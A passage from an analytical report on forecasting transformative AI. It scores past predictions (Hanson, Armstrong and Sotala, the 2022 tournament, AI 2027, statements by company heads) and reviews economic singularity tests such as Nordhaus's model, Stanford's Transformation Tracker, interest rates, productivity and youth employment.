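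Hanson prefers to ask experienced researchers how far their own subfield has come in the past 20 years, because they have spent that time working on its problems and know what remains unsolved. If they say it has covered 10% of the distance to human-level performance, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years at the same pace. In 2012, Hanson concluded from such answers that human-level AI was at least a century away. He also considers a sudden breakthrough unlikely, since most innovation consists of many small improvements. Even in the history of locomotives, the biggest jumps in performance account for only a small part of the total gain.

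Hanson's caution comes partly from experience. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he recalls reading about impressive AI demonstrations in 1983, when he was a 25-year-old physics student. He thought AI was close to overtaking people at most kinds of thinking, so he left his course and spent nine years in AI research. He now believes that such demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950 and that people are bad at judging how far AI still has to go. Writing when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150 and was fairly sure it would not arrive within 30 years.

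The weakest part of Hanson's argument is its assumption that progress continues at a constant pace. If each 20-year period brought twice as much progress as the one before, the remaining 90% would take about 48 years instead of 180. Recent progress in software has been far faster than that. METR's task horizon grew more than 270-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, released about three years apart. Hanson accepted in 2019 that past experience would stop being relevant if the kind of problems, tools and people in the field changed. That has arguably happened, because general models have replaced many of the specialised methods researchers were using when he asked them. Their old answers are now a poor guide to the date. It would be a better test to ask researchers in robotics and other slower subfields again, and their answers might still support a long timeline.

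Hanson expects the economic effect to be fast once human-level AI is as cheap to rent as a human worker. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he thinks the slow supply of people is the limit on growth today. Within months, a factory can produce goods worth as much as it cost to build, so he expects output to double in about the same time once factories can also make the workers. He suggests watching AI's share of all payments for work, which he describes as very low and rising very slowly. This share measures whether AI outweighs people in the income sense, and it could give a late warning because AI, like the combine harvester, could do a great deal of work for a small share of income.

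### Ninety-five dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. Some statements needed interpretation. For example, "within thirty years" could be a range or a deadline, and the two readings give dates 15 years apart.

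Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The mathematician I. J. Good kept making forecasts in that range, though for slightly different milestones. Muehlhauser reports that in 1959 Good guessed a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he predicted an explosion in machine intelligence in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994.

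Armstrong and Sotala found the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, and took this as a reason to doubt the more recent ones. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so this group leaves out long-range predictions that were still open. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of the 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

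Their most quoted finding was that experts predicted much the same dates as everyone else. Of the expert predictions, 21 of 62 (34%) fell in the 16-to-25-year range, compared with 13 of 33 others (39%). But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this comparison to a misread spreadsheet column, and both men agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert made it. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. The "experts" also included Brad Darrach, a journalist whose 1970 *Life* article attributed to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky a prediction that Minsky denied making.

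AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned-up version of the data. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and entries collected in a biased way, and added some missing predictions, leaving 65. It also sorted the forecasters by what they worked on. The first two columns of figures below are from Armstrong's own replacement analysis, which Grace published. The dates are from AI Impacts.

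| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI over 75 years ahead | Median date in predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups are small (six futurists and six others since 2000), but the 18-year gap between the two kinds of researcher suggests a selection effect. People who expect general AI soon have more reason to work on it, so asking only them for a date will probably produce an earlier answer than asking the whole field.

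Public statements are subject to another selection effect, because people with surprising views have more reason to announce them. AI Impacts compared the statements with seven surveys of similar people. The dates were 7 to 23 years later than in the statements in three surveys, within the expected range in three, and two years earlier in one. AI Impacts estimates the overall difference at roughly a decade.

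The same bias may have made early AI researchers look more optimistic than they were. All six of the dataset's predictions from before 1980 were for AI within 30 years. But Muehlhauser describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in which only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years.

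## How have recent AI forecasts scored against events?

Few older predictions about AI came with probabilities, so nobody could check whether the forecasters were overconfident. Since 2022, several groups have published forecasts with numbers and deadlines, and some of those deadlines have now passed. Many people read the results as showing that forecasters underestimate how fast AI's abilities will improve and overestimate how soon its economic effects will arrive. The scores support the claim about abilities better than the claim about the economy, and all of them cover the same few years.

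### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises the scores. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI's actual results on four tests.

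| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These percentages are probably the chances people gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. A well-calibrated forecaster should see one result in five land in the top fifth of the range they expected. For the superforecasters, all four did, or came close. If the four tests were independent, that would happen to a well-calibrated forecaster about once in 600 tries, but the same advances in language models raised all four scores. The superforecasters clearly underestimated those advances, but this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate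 ones.

Across all 38 questions, the Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant, so the specialists' better forecasts about AI did not give them a clear lead overall. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

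Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

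Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the specialists' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. Participants were too optimistic about technologies that depend on building plants and cutting costs, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

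The Institute had hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about the risks humanity faces by 2100. A good score on these questions is therefore little reason to believe someone's forecast for 2100.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel has also underestimated AI so far, although its 2026 questions do not close until the end of the year. In late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher.

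However, a reader commenting on the results noted that the set had only 15 hard problems, so each one is worth almost seven percentage points. The median forecast was equivalent to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. The experts were still wrong by four years, but that error depends on only a few problems.

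In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest task horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The longest horizon when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

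The median expert also gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster's date was 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If the 80% horizon doubles every 196 days, the slowest of METR's trends for the 50% horizon, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2026.

In answers published in February 2026, the panel also predicted that AI would overtake top forecasters within the next few years. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses these answers. By July, the best AI systems had probably matched top forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The Institute cautions that the results fit parity better than a lead for AI, so the panel's forecast could still prove right.

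### A survey that covered revenue as well

Around the end of 2024, the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had worked in AI or studied it, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

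| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
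| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, with two almost exact, two too low and one too high. The survey's only economic forecast, for revenue, was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling that gives $19.2 billion, still far short of the result.

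The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, so the Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. However, three questions are too few to tell much about the forecasters' skill.

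People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. As in the tournament, one year's results could not show whose long-range view was better.

### AI 2027 and the authors' grades

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI agents automate coding, then AI research, and produce superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar scenario in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, most of the 2021 scenario came true. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he expected, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen.

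AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast events are moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means they are taking twice as long. The overall pace of the measurable predictions was about 0.65. The scenario's decisive year runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 moves it to between 32 and 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the dates later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

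The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the predictions were averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating, which gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The choice of method alone moves the projected start of the decisive year by 11 months, from May 2027 at 84% to April 2028 at 58%.

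The individual results were mixed. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's 80% task horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory the scenario's authors say they intended, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one they published, which contained an error. The lower figure is the fairer grade because readers in 2025 saw only the published graph.

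The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the authors told the newsletter Second Thoughts that it was low mostly because they had revised their starting point. They had overestimated AI's usefulness in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year, so the grade reflected little progress, although the authors believe AI improved a great deal that year.

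The authors used their own judgement to grade the scenario's descriptions of events, and rated most of them as on schedule. They gave themselves credit for predicting that agents would be impressive but unreliable and would struggle to attract ordinary users. They acknowledged that the race between companies was closer than they had described, with the leader at most two months ahead instead of three to nine. Some predictions were too vague to grade with confidence. One was that companies would update their models "frequently", which a reader had taken to mean every day or week. Another was that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. A chatbot did call itself "MechaHitler", but users had partly prompted it, so the authors could not decide how far this counted against them.

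*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% in August. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the AI Futures Project had dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench Verified, and the predictions for computing power in late 2025. It also recorded two clear misses, as China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort and the survey used to measure public concern about AI showed no increase.

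The grade changed again in November, after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The 1.7 figure seems to start from METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase, and 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is roughly 1.7.

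This is weak evidence for such a large revision. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. An item the authors graded at 17% early in the year was ahead of schedule by November, probably because of poor measurement as well as rapid progress.

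In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the *AI 2027* scenario with data from inside AI companies. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He concludes that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks AI could do by more than a hundredfold. Some of that gap arises because METR measures task length by timing generally skilled programmers. A specialist who knows the work might finish up to ten times faster, but that difference would still leave a large error.

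Self-grading is an obvious weakness of these results. The forecasters chose what to measure, how to weight it and which items to drop, and they use the grades to support their new forecasts. But there is little sign that they were especially lenient at first. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review of the mid-2025 predictions, judged events to be only about a month behind schedule. A bigger problem is that the items are correlated. More computing power improves benchmark scores, better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more computing power, so 15 such predictions are much weaker evidence than 15 independent ones.

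### What company heads said

Heads of AI companies have made bolder claims about the economy, but few of their deadlines have passed.

| Statement | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, January 2025: agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output in 2025 | End of 2025 | Agents arrived, mainly in programming; little evidence of changed output |
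| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months and may write nearly all of it in 12 | September 2025 and March 2026 | Late, even at Anthropic |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2030 | Open |
| Elon Musk: artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026 | End of 2026 | Due now, with no agreed test |
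| Anthropic: powerful AI by early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open |

Altman was right about agents joining the workforce in programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and its use had grown tenfold in three months. Evidence of an effect on companies' output is much harder to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists studies in which AI raised productivity by 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development. These gains on particular kinds of work don't show that whole companies produced more. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, points out that OpenAI's own research found no correlation between a company's use of AI and its revenue per employee. The benefits might take longer to appear, but Altman's statement was about 2025.

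Amodei's claim about code is the easiest to check. In May 2026, two months after his later deadline, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. He got the date wrong, but only by months at his own company. Most other companies were probably well behind Anthropic.

His warning about jobs cannot be proved wrong before 2030. Official statistics would clearly show unemployment of 10%, but checking the claim about entry-level jobs requires a fixed list of occupations and a starting date. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people with up to a year's experience made up 7% of new hires at 15 large technology companies in late 2025, down from 15% in 2023. Forecasters on its panel disagreed about whether AI or the wider economy caused the drop.

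*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* lists Musk's date for AGI as the most aggressive public claim. His supporters and critics can both claim to be right, since some researchers already consider today's systems generally intelligent and many others do not. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an author at Redwood Research gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true and complained that it lacked intermediate predictions that people could check.

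Words such as "may" and "could" also make these statements hard to score. If Altman meant a 30% chance, one failure is very little evidence about his judgement. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that he described having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as an internal goal and said OpenAI might completely fail to reach it. Company heads have a financial reason to sound optimistic, because bold claims help attract investors and staff.

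### Too slow on ability, too fast on the economy?

In a version of the popular reading quoted by Epoch AI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The tournament's and the panel's forecasts were too low, which fits the part about ability, and Altman's and Amodei's statements fit the part about usefulness. But the two groups differ in more than what they forecast. Superforecasters tend to expect little change, while company heads have reasons to promise a lot, so comparing the groups cannot show that abilities are generally easier to underestimate than economic effects.

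Comparing both kinds of forecast from the same people would be better. The AI Digest participants were roughly right about benchmarks but greatly underestimated revenue, which is the reverse of the pattern. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about a coding benchmark and slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue. However, revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not what they gain from it. The three companies' $30.4 billion in revenue was about 0.1% of US GDP, so a forecaster could underestimate it by half and still overestimate AI's effect on the economy. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario fits the pattern better, because the Diplomacy result came earlier than it predicted and the propaganda it predicted did not appear.

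Whether forecasts underestimate or overestimate AI may depend more on how easily the work can be checked than on whether they concern ability or economics. The forecaster at Redwood Research had expected AI's task horizon on easily checked software work to be about four times METR's figure, but now puts it at about 20 times. The same forecaster estimates that the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than METR's. Naam thinks that shortfall is far larger. If ease of checking is the explanation, forecasters will continue to underestimate AI on tests with clear answers and overestimate it in jobs without clear answers, which make up most of the economy.

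There are too few independent cases to settle the question. The tournament, the panel and the 2021 scenario all underestimated AI abilities, but if over- and underestimates were equally likely, three independent forecasts would all be too low one time in eight. These three also weren't independent, because they all depended on the same surge in language models. Only two of the company heads' economic statements had clearly reached their deadlines by December 2026. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and include labour force participation in rich countries and software's share of US GDP. The people who answered them also forecast the benchmarks, so their scores will allow a fairer comparison between forecasts of AI abilities and forecasts of economic effects.

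## Can a forecast for 2050 be tested before 2050?

A theory of how machines overtake labour usually implies that some quantities will change years before others. If machines are going to do most of the work, for example, their owners' share of income should rise well before growth reaches 30%. Economists can check the early ones now. If one of them doesn't change, the theory is wrong or its date is too early. If it does change, something other than AI may be the cause.

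### Nordhaus's model

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, devised the best-known early tests. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) uses "singularity" to mean the point after which progress in computing and AI makes economic growth rise rapidly. Nordhaus (2017), a revised manuscript of the same paper, sets the threshold at 20% growth a year.

His model has one kind of worker and one kind of machine, called information capital. The growth rate of output is

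capital share × (growth in machines' efficiency + growth in their number) + labour share × growth in labour

Suppose the workforce is constant, machines become 10% more efficient each year, and their number grows by 5% a year. Output then grows 6% a year if the capital share is 40%, and 12% if it is 80%. Higher output also pays for more machines. If their number grows 15% a year as a result, output grows 20% a year at the 80% share.

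The capital share rises in this way only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is above 1. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year, and growth became explosive after about 70 years. Wages also soared, although workers' share of income fell towards zero, so rising wages would not be evidence against his version of the singularity.

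### Six tests

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Estimates are close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| The capital share of income rises | It rose by almost 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Positive |
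| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Its share is rising, especially that of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| If statistics miss progress in computing, the industries that use computers show unexplained productivity gains | There were no broad gains up to 2014 | Negative |

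Summaries of the paper give different numbers of tests because Nordhaus changed the tests between drafts. Futurism counted seven in the 2015 version. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion, lists six, including wages and the price of capital goods.

Nordhaus estimated how long the trends behind the two positive results would take to reach a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when the capital share passes 80%. The American capital share was about 40% and rising by 0.47 points a year, so it would reach 80% around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

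Later data support him on the capital share. His trend implies that it would rise by about five points between 2015 and 2026. But the labour share in American business has probably fallen by no more than four points since 2010, so the non-labour share has risen less than he projected.

His extrapolation is less convincing as a forecast for 2100, because a singularity is an acceleration and a straight line leaves out any acceleration. If the capital share began to rise by two points a year, it would gain the same 40 points in 20 years. The fall in the ratio of capital to output is also poor evidence against a singularity, because machines that become much more productive might produce more output from less capital.

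Nordhaus also compared 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 onwards to see whether people spend more on goods that become cheaper. The categories with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This fits Moll and Imas's expectation that spending will move towards things machines can't make, although the effect has been very small so far.

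### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker is a monthly update of this approach. The Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's tests (productivity growth, the capital share and information capital) and adds others, for a total of 12 indicators. The Lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because theory doesn't clearly predict its direction, and Nordhaus's other two tests because they are hard to measure regularly.

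The Lab first adjusts each indicator so that a rise points towards transformation. A share of income or capital cannot exceed 100%, so the Lab converts each share *p* into ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper limit. It then fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The fitted model also describes how long unusually high or low values tend to last.

The next step is to simulate many artificial histories from this model and refit the trend to each one, which shows how uncertain the original trend is. Each refitted model produces simulated values for the years after 2019, which vary around the trend's level in 2010, as if the trend had gone flat that year. The Lab compares the indicator's latest one-year average with the simulated averages. A value at or below their 20th percentile is "contradictory" evidence, one from the 80th up to the 95th is "mild" and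 one at the 95th or above is "strong". Values between the 20th and 80th percentiles are "neutral".

| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
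| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; supply-chain capital share in electronics; highest supply-chain capital share in any industry |
| Contradictory | None |

The supply-chain capital share is the fraction of a product's price that goes to owners of capital at every stage of its supply chain. Suppose a computer chip costs $100. The manufacturer pays $20 to its workers, keeps $40 for its owners and pays $40 to suppliers, who divide it equally between their own workers and owners. The capital share is then 60%. If it reached 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid human work at any stage, which is close to Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI. In electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly.

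### How much the readings prove

Some high readings would occur by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the simulated ranges were accurate, each indicator would have a 5% chance of a strong reading. With 12 independent indicators, the chance of at least one strong reading would be 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%, and the chance of at least two would be 12%. The chance of six or more mild or strong readings would be about 2%.

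But the indicators are not independent. An investment boom in computers and software can raise several of them at once, so a cluster of high readings is more likely than this calculation implies. Small movements can also change the count. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists two strong, three mild and seven neutral readings for May, so one indicator seems to have crossed a cut-off by July.

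A bigger problem is that the method counts old trends as new evidence. The ranges stay centred on 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising at its old pace moves further from the centre every year and can eventually get a strong reading. The Lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. It chose this method so that persistent trends would count and declining indicators would have to recover before they counted. That is reasonable for measuring how far the economy has moved since 2010, but comparing each indicator with its earlier trend, extended to the present, would be a better test of whether AI has changed anything.

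The three growth indicators are the most direct test of explosive growth, and all are neutral. The mild reading for information equipment is also weak evidence, because its share has only returned to its level in the early 2000s, after the internet boom, and no singularity followed then.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors might react to transformative AI before it has any effect on output. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that an expected transformation would raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have even less. Borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract savings in either case. Without the risk of extinction, the standard formula is

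r = d + g × s

Here r is the real interest rate, d is impatience, g is the expected growth rate of consumption, and s is how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. With d at 1% and s at 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

Interest rates far below 31% show that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but they could still think it has a substantial chance. Suppose growth will either stay at 2% or jump to 30% after ten years. If it stays at 2%, a promise of $1 in 30 years is worth 41 cents today, which corresponds to an interest rate of 3%. If it jumps, people will be more than 200 times richer by then, so the promise is worth less than half a cent. With a 20% chance of the jump, the promise is worth 33 cents on average, and the interest rate is 3.8%. Government borrowing or monetary policy could easily cause the same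 0.8-point increase. Even a 50% chance of the jump raises the rate only to 5.4%.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth with inflation-linked bonds from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before higher growth over the following 10 to 20 years. But the American data begin in 1999 and the periods overlap, so there are few independent cases. They found similar results using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. None of this evidence shows how markets would react to expected growth of 30%.

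In the online essay that became this paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Investors who think the market is wrong may not be able to correct it, because a bet against 30-year bonds can lose money for years before others change their minds.

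Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also questions whether growth must make people less willing to save, arguing that the effect depends on what growth brings. If it brings more of the same goods, an extra dollar is worth less to people once they are richer, so they have less reason to save. But if it brings new goods, such as a treatment that adds 20 healthy years to life, people might save more now to afford them.

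*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) predicts higher interest rates for a different reason. In its model, a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, so households compete for wealth beforehand. Nordhaus, by contrast, writes that real rates would fall to zero as growth accelerates, although in his equations the output of each machine keeps rising, which should raise returns. Economists would have to agree on the mechanism before anyone could convert an interest rate into a reliable date for transformative AI.

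Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would lower share prices further.

### American investment and productivity

Investment is the clearest sign of AI in the current economic data. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports a surge in spending on data centres and the equipment inside them. Demand has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs. Software prices have also risen, and together these increases are large enough to raise overall inflation.

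EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) links to a report that AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026. This spending shows that companies expect large returns, but the growth it adds doesn't mean AI is replacing labour, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody later finds a profitable use for it. A fast transition to AI labour would require this kind of spending, but an investment bubble would produce it too.

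The evidence on productivity is more disputed. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, thinks firms are starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI, as his J-curve predicts. He adds that confirming a trend will take several more periods of strong growth.

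Part of his evidence was a revision of the job figures. Statisticians cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, which meant that fewer people had produced the year's output. But the difference is only about 0.25% of American jobs, so it can explain at most about 0.25 of the 1.3 percentage points by which productivity growth exceeded its average.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, responded to such claims by saying that AI was visible everywhere except in the new economic data. Carollo and colleagues accept that productivity growth has risen in recent years but think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They still expect AI to eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity. The latest yearly growth in output per hour, 2.1%, is below Brynjolfsson's figure for 2025, and his own Lab rates labour productivity as neutral. This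 growth could be the start of a real take-off or just an ordinary good year.

### Jobs for young workers

Some economists expect AI to affect young workers first, because they often do routine tasks that AI can take over and have less of the experience that AI lacks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks employment with payroll records from 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could affect.

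| Yearly change in employment since November 2022 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 22–25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |
| Workers of all ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |

By April 2026 these rates add up to a fall of about 12% for young workers in the most exposed jobs and a rise of about 7% in the least exposed. Young people's employment has also done worse in occupations where users hand whole tasks to AI, but shows no clear pattern where people mainly work together with AI.

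The overall effect on employment is small, because workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample. If they were spread across occupations like everyone else, those in the most exposed occupations held about 2.8% of all jobs, and a 12% fall in their employment would remove about one job in 300. The sample leaves out firms that opened or closed during the five years, so it could miss young people who found work at new companies.

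Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that the decline remained after they accounted for interest rates and remote work and excluded technology companies. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. But Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, where it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring.

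The most useful of these studies compare firms. Many things changed for young office workers after 2022, but a decline caused by AI should be larger at firms that use it more. The American and Danish results conflict on this point. The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause, since few American firms were using it as late as autumn 2023. AI could still have caused more of the recent decline than of the early decline.

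### Public bets

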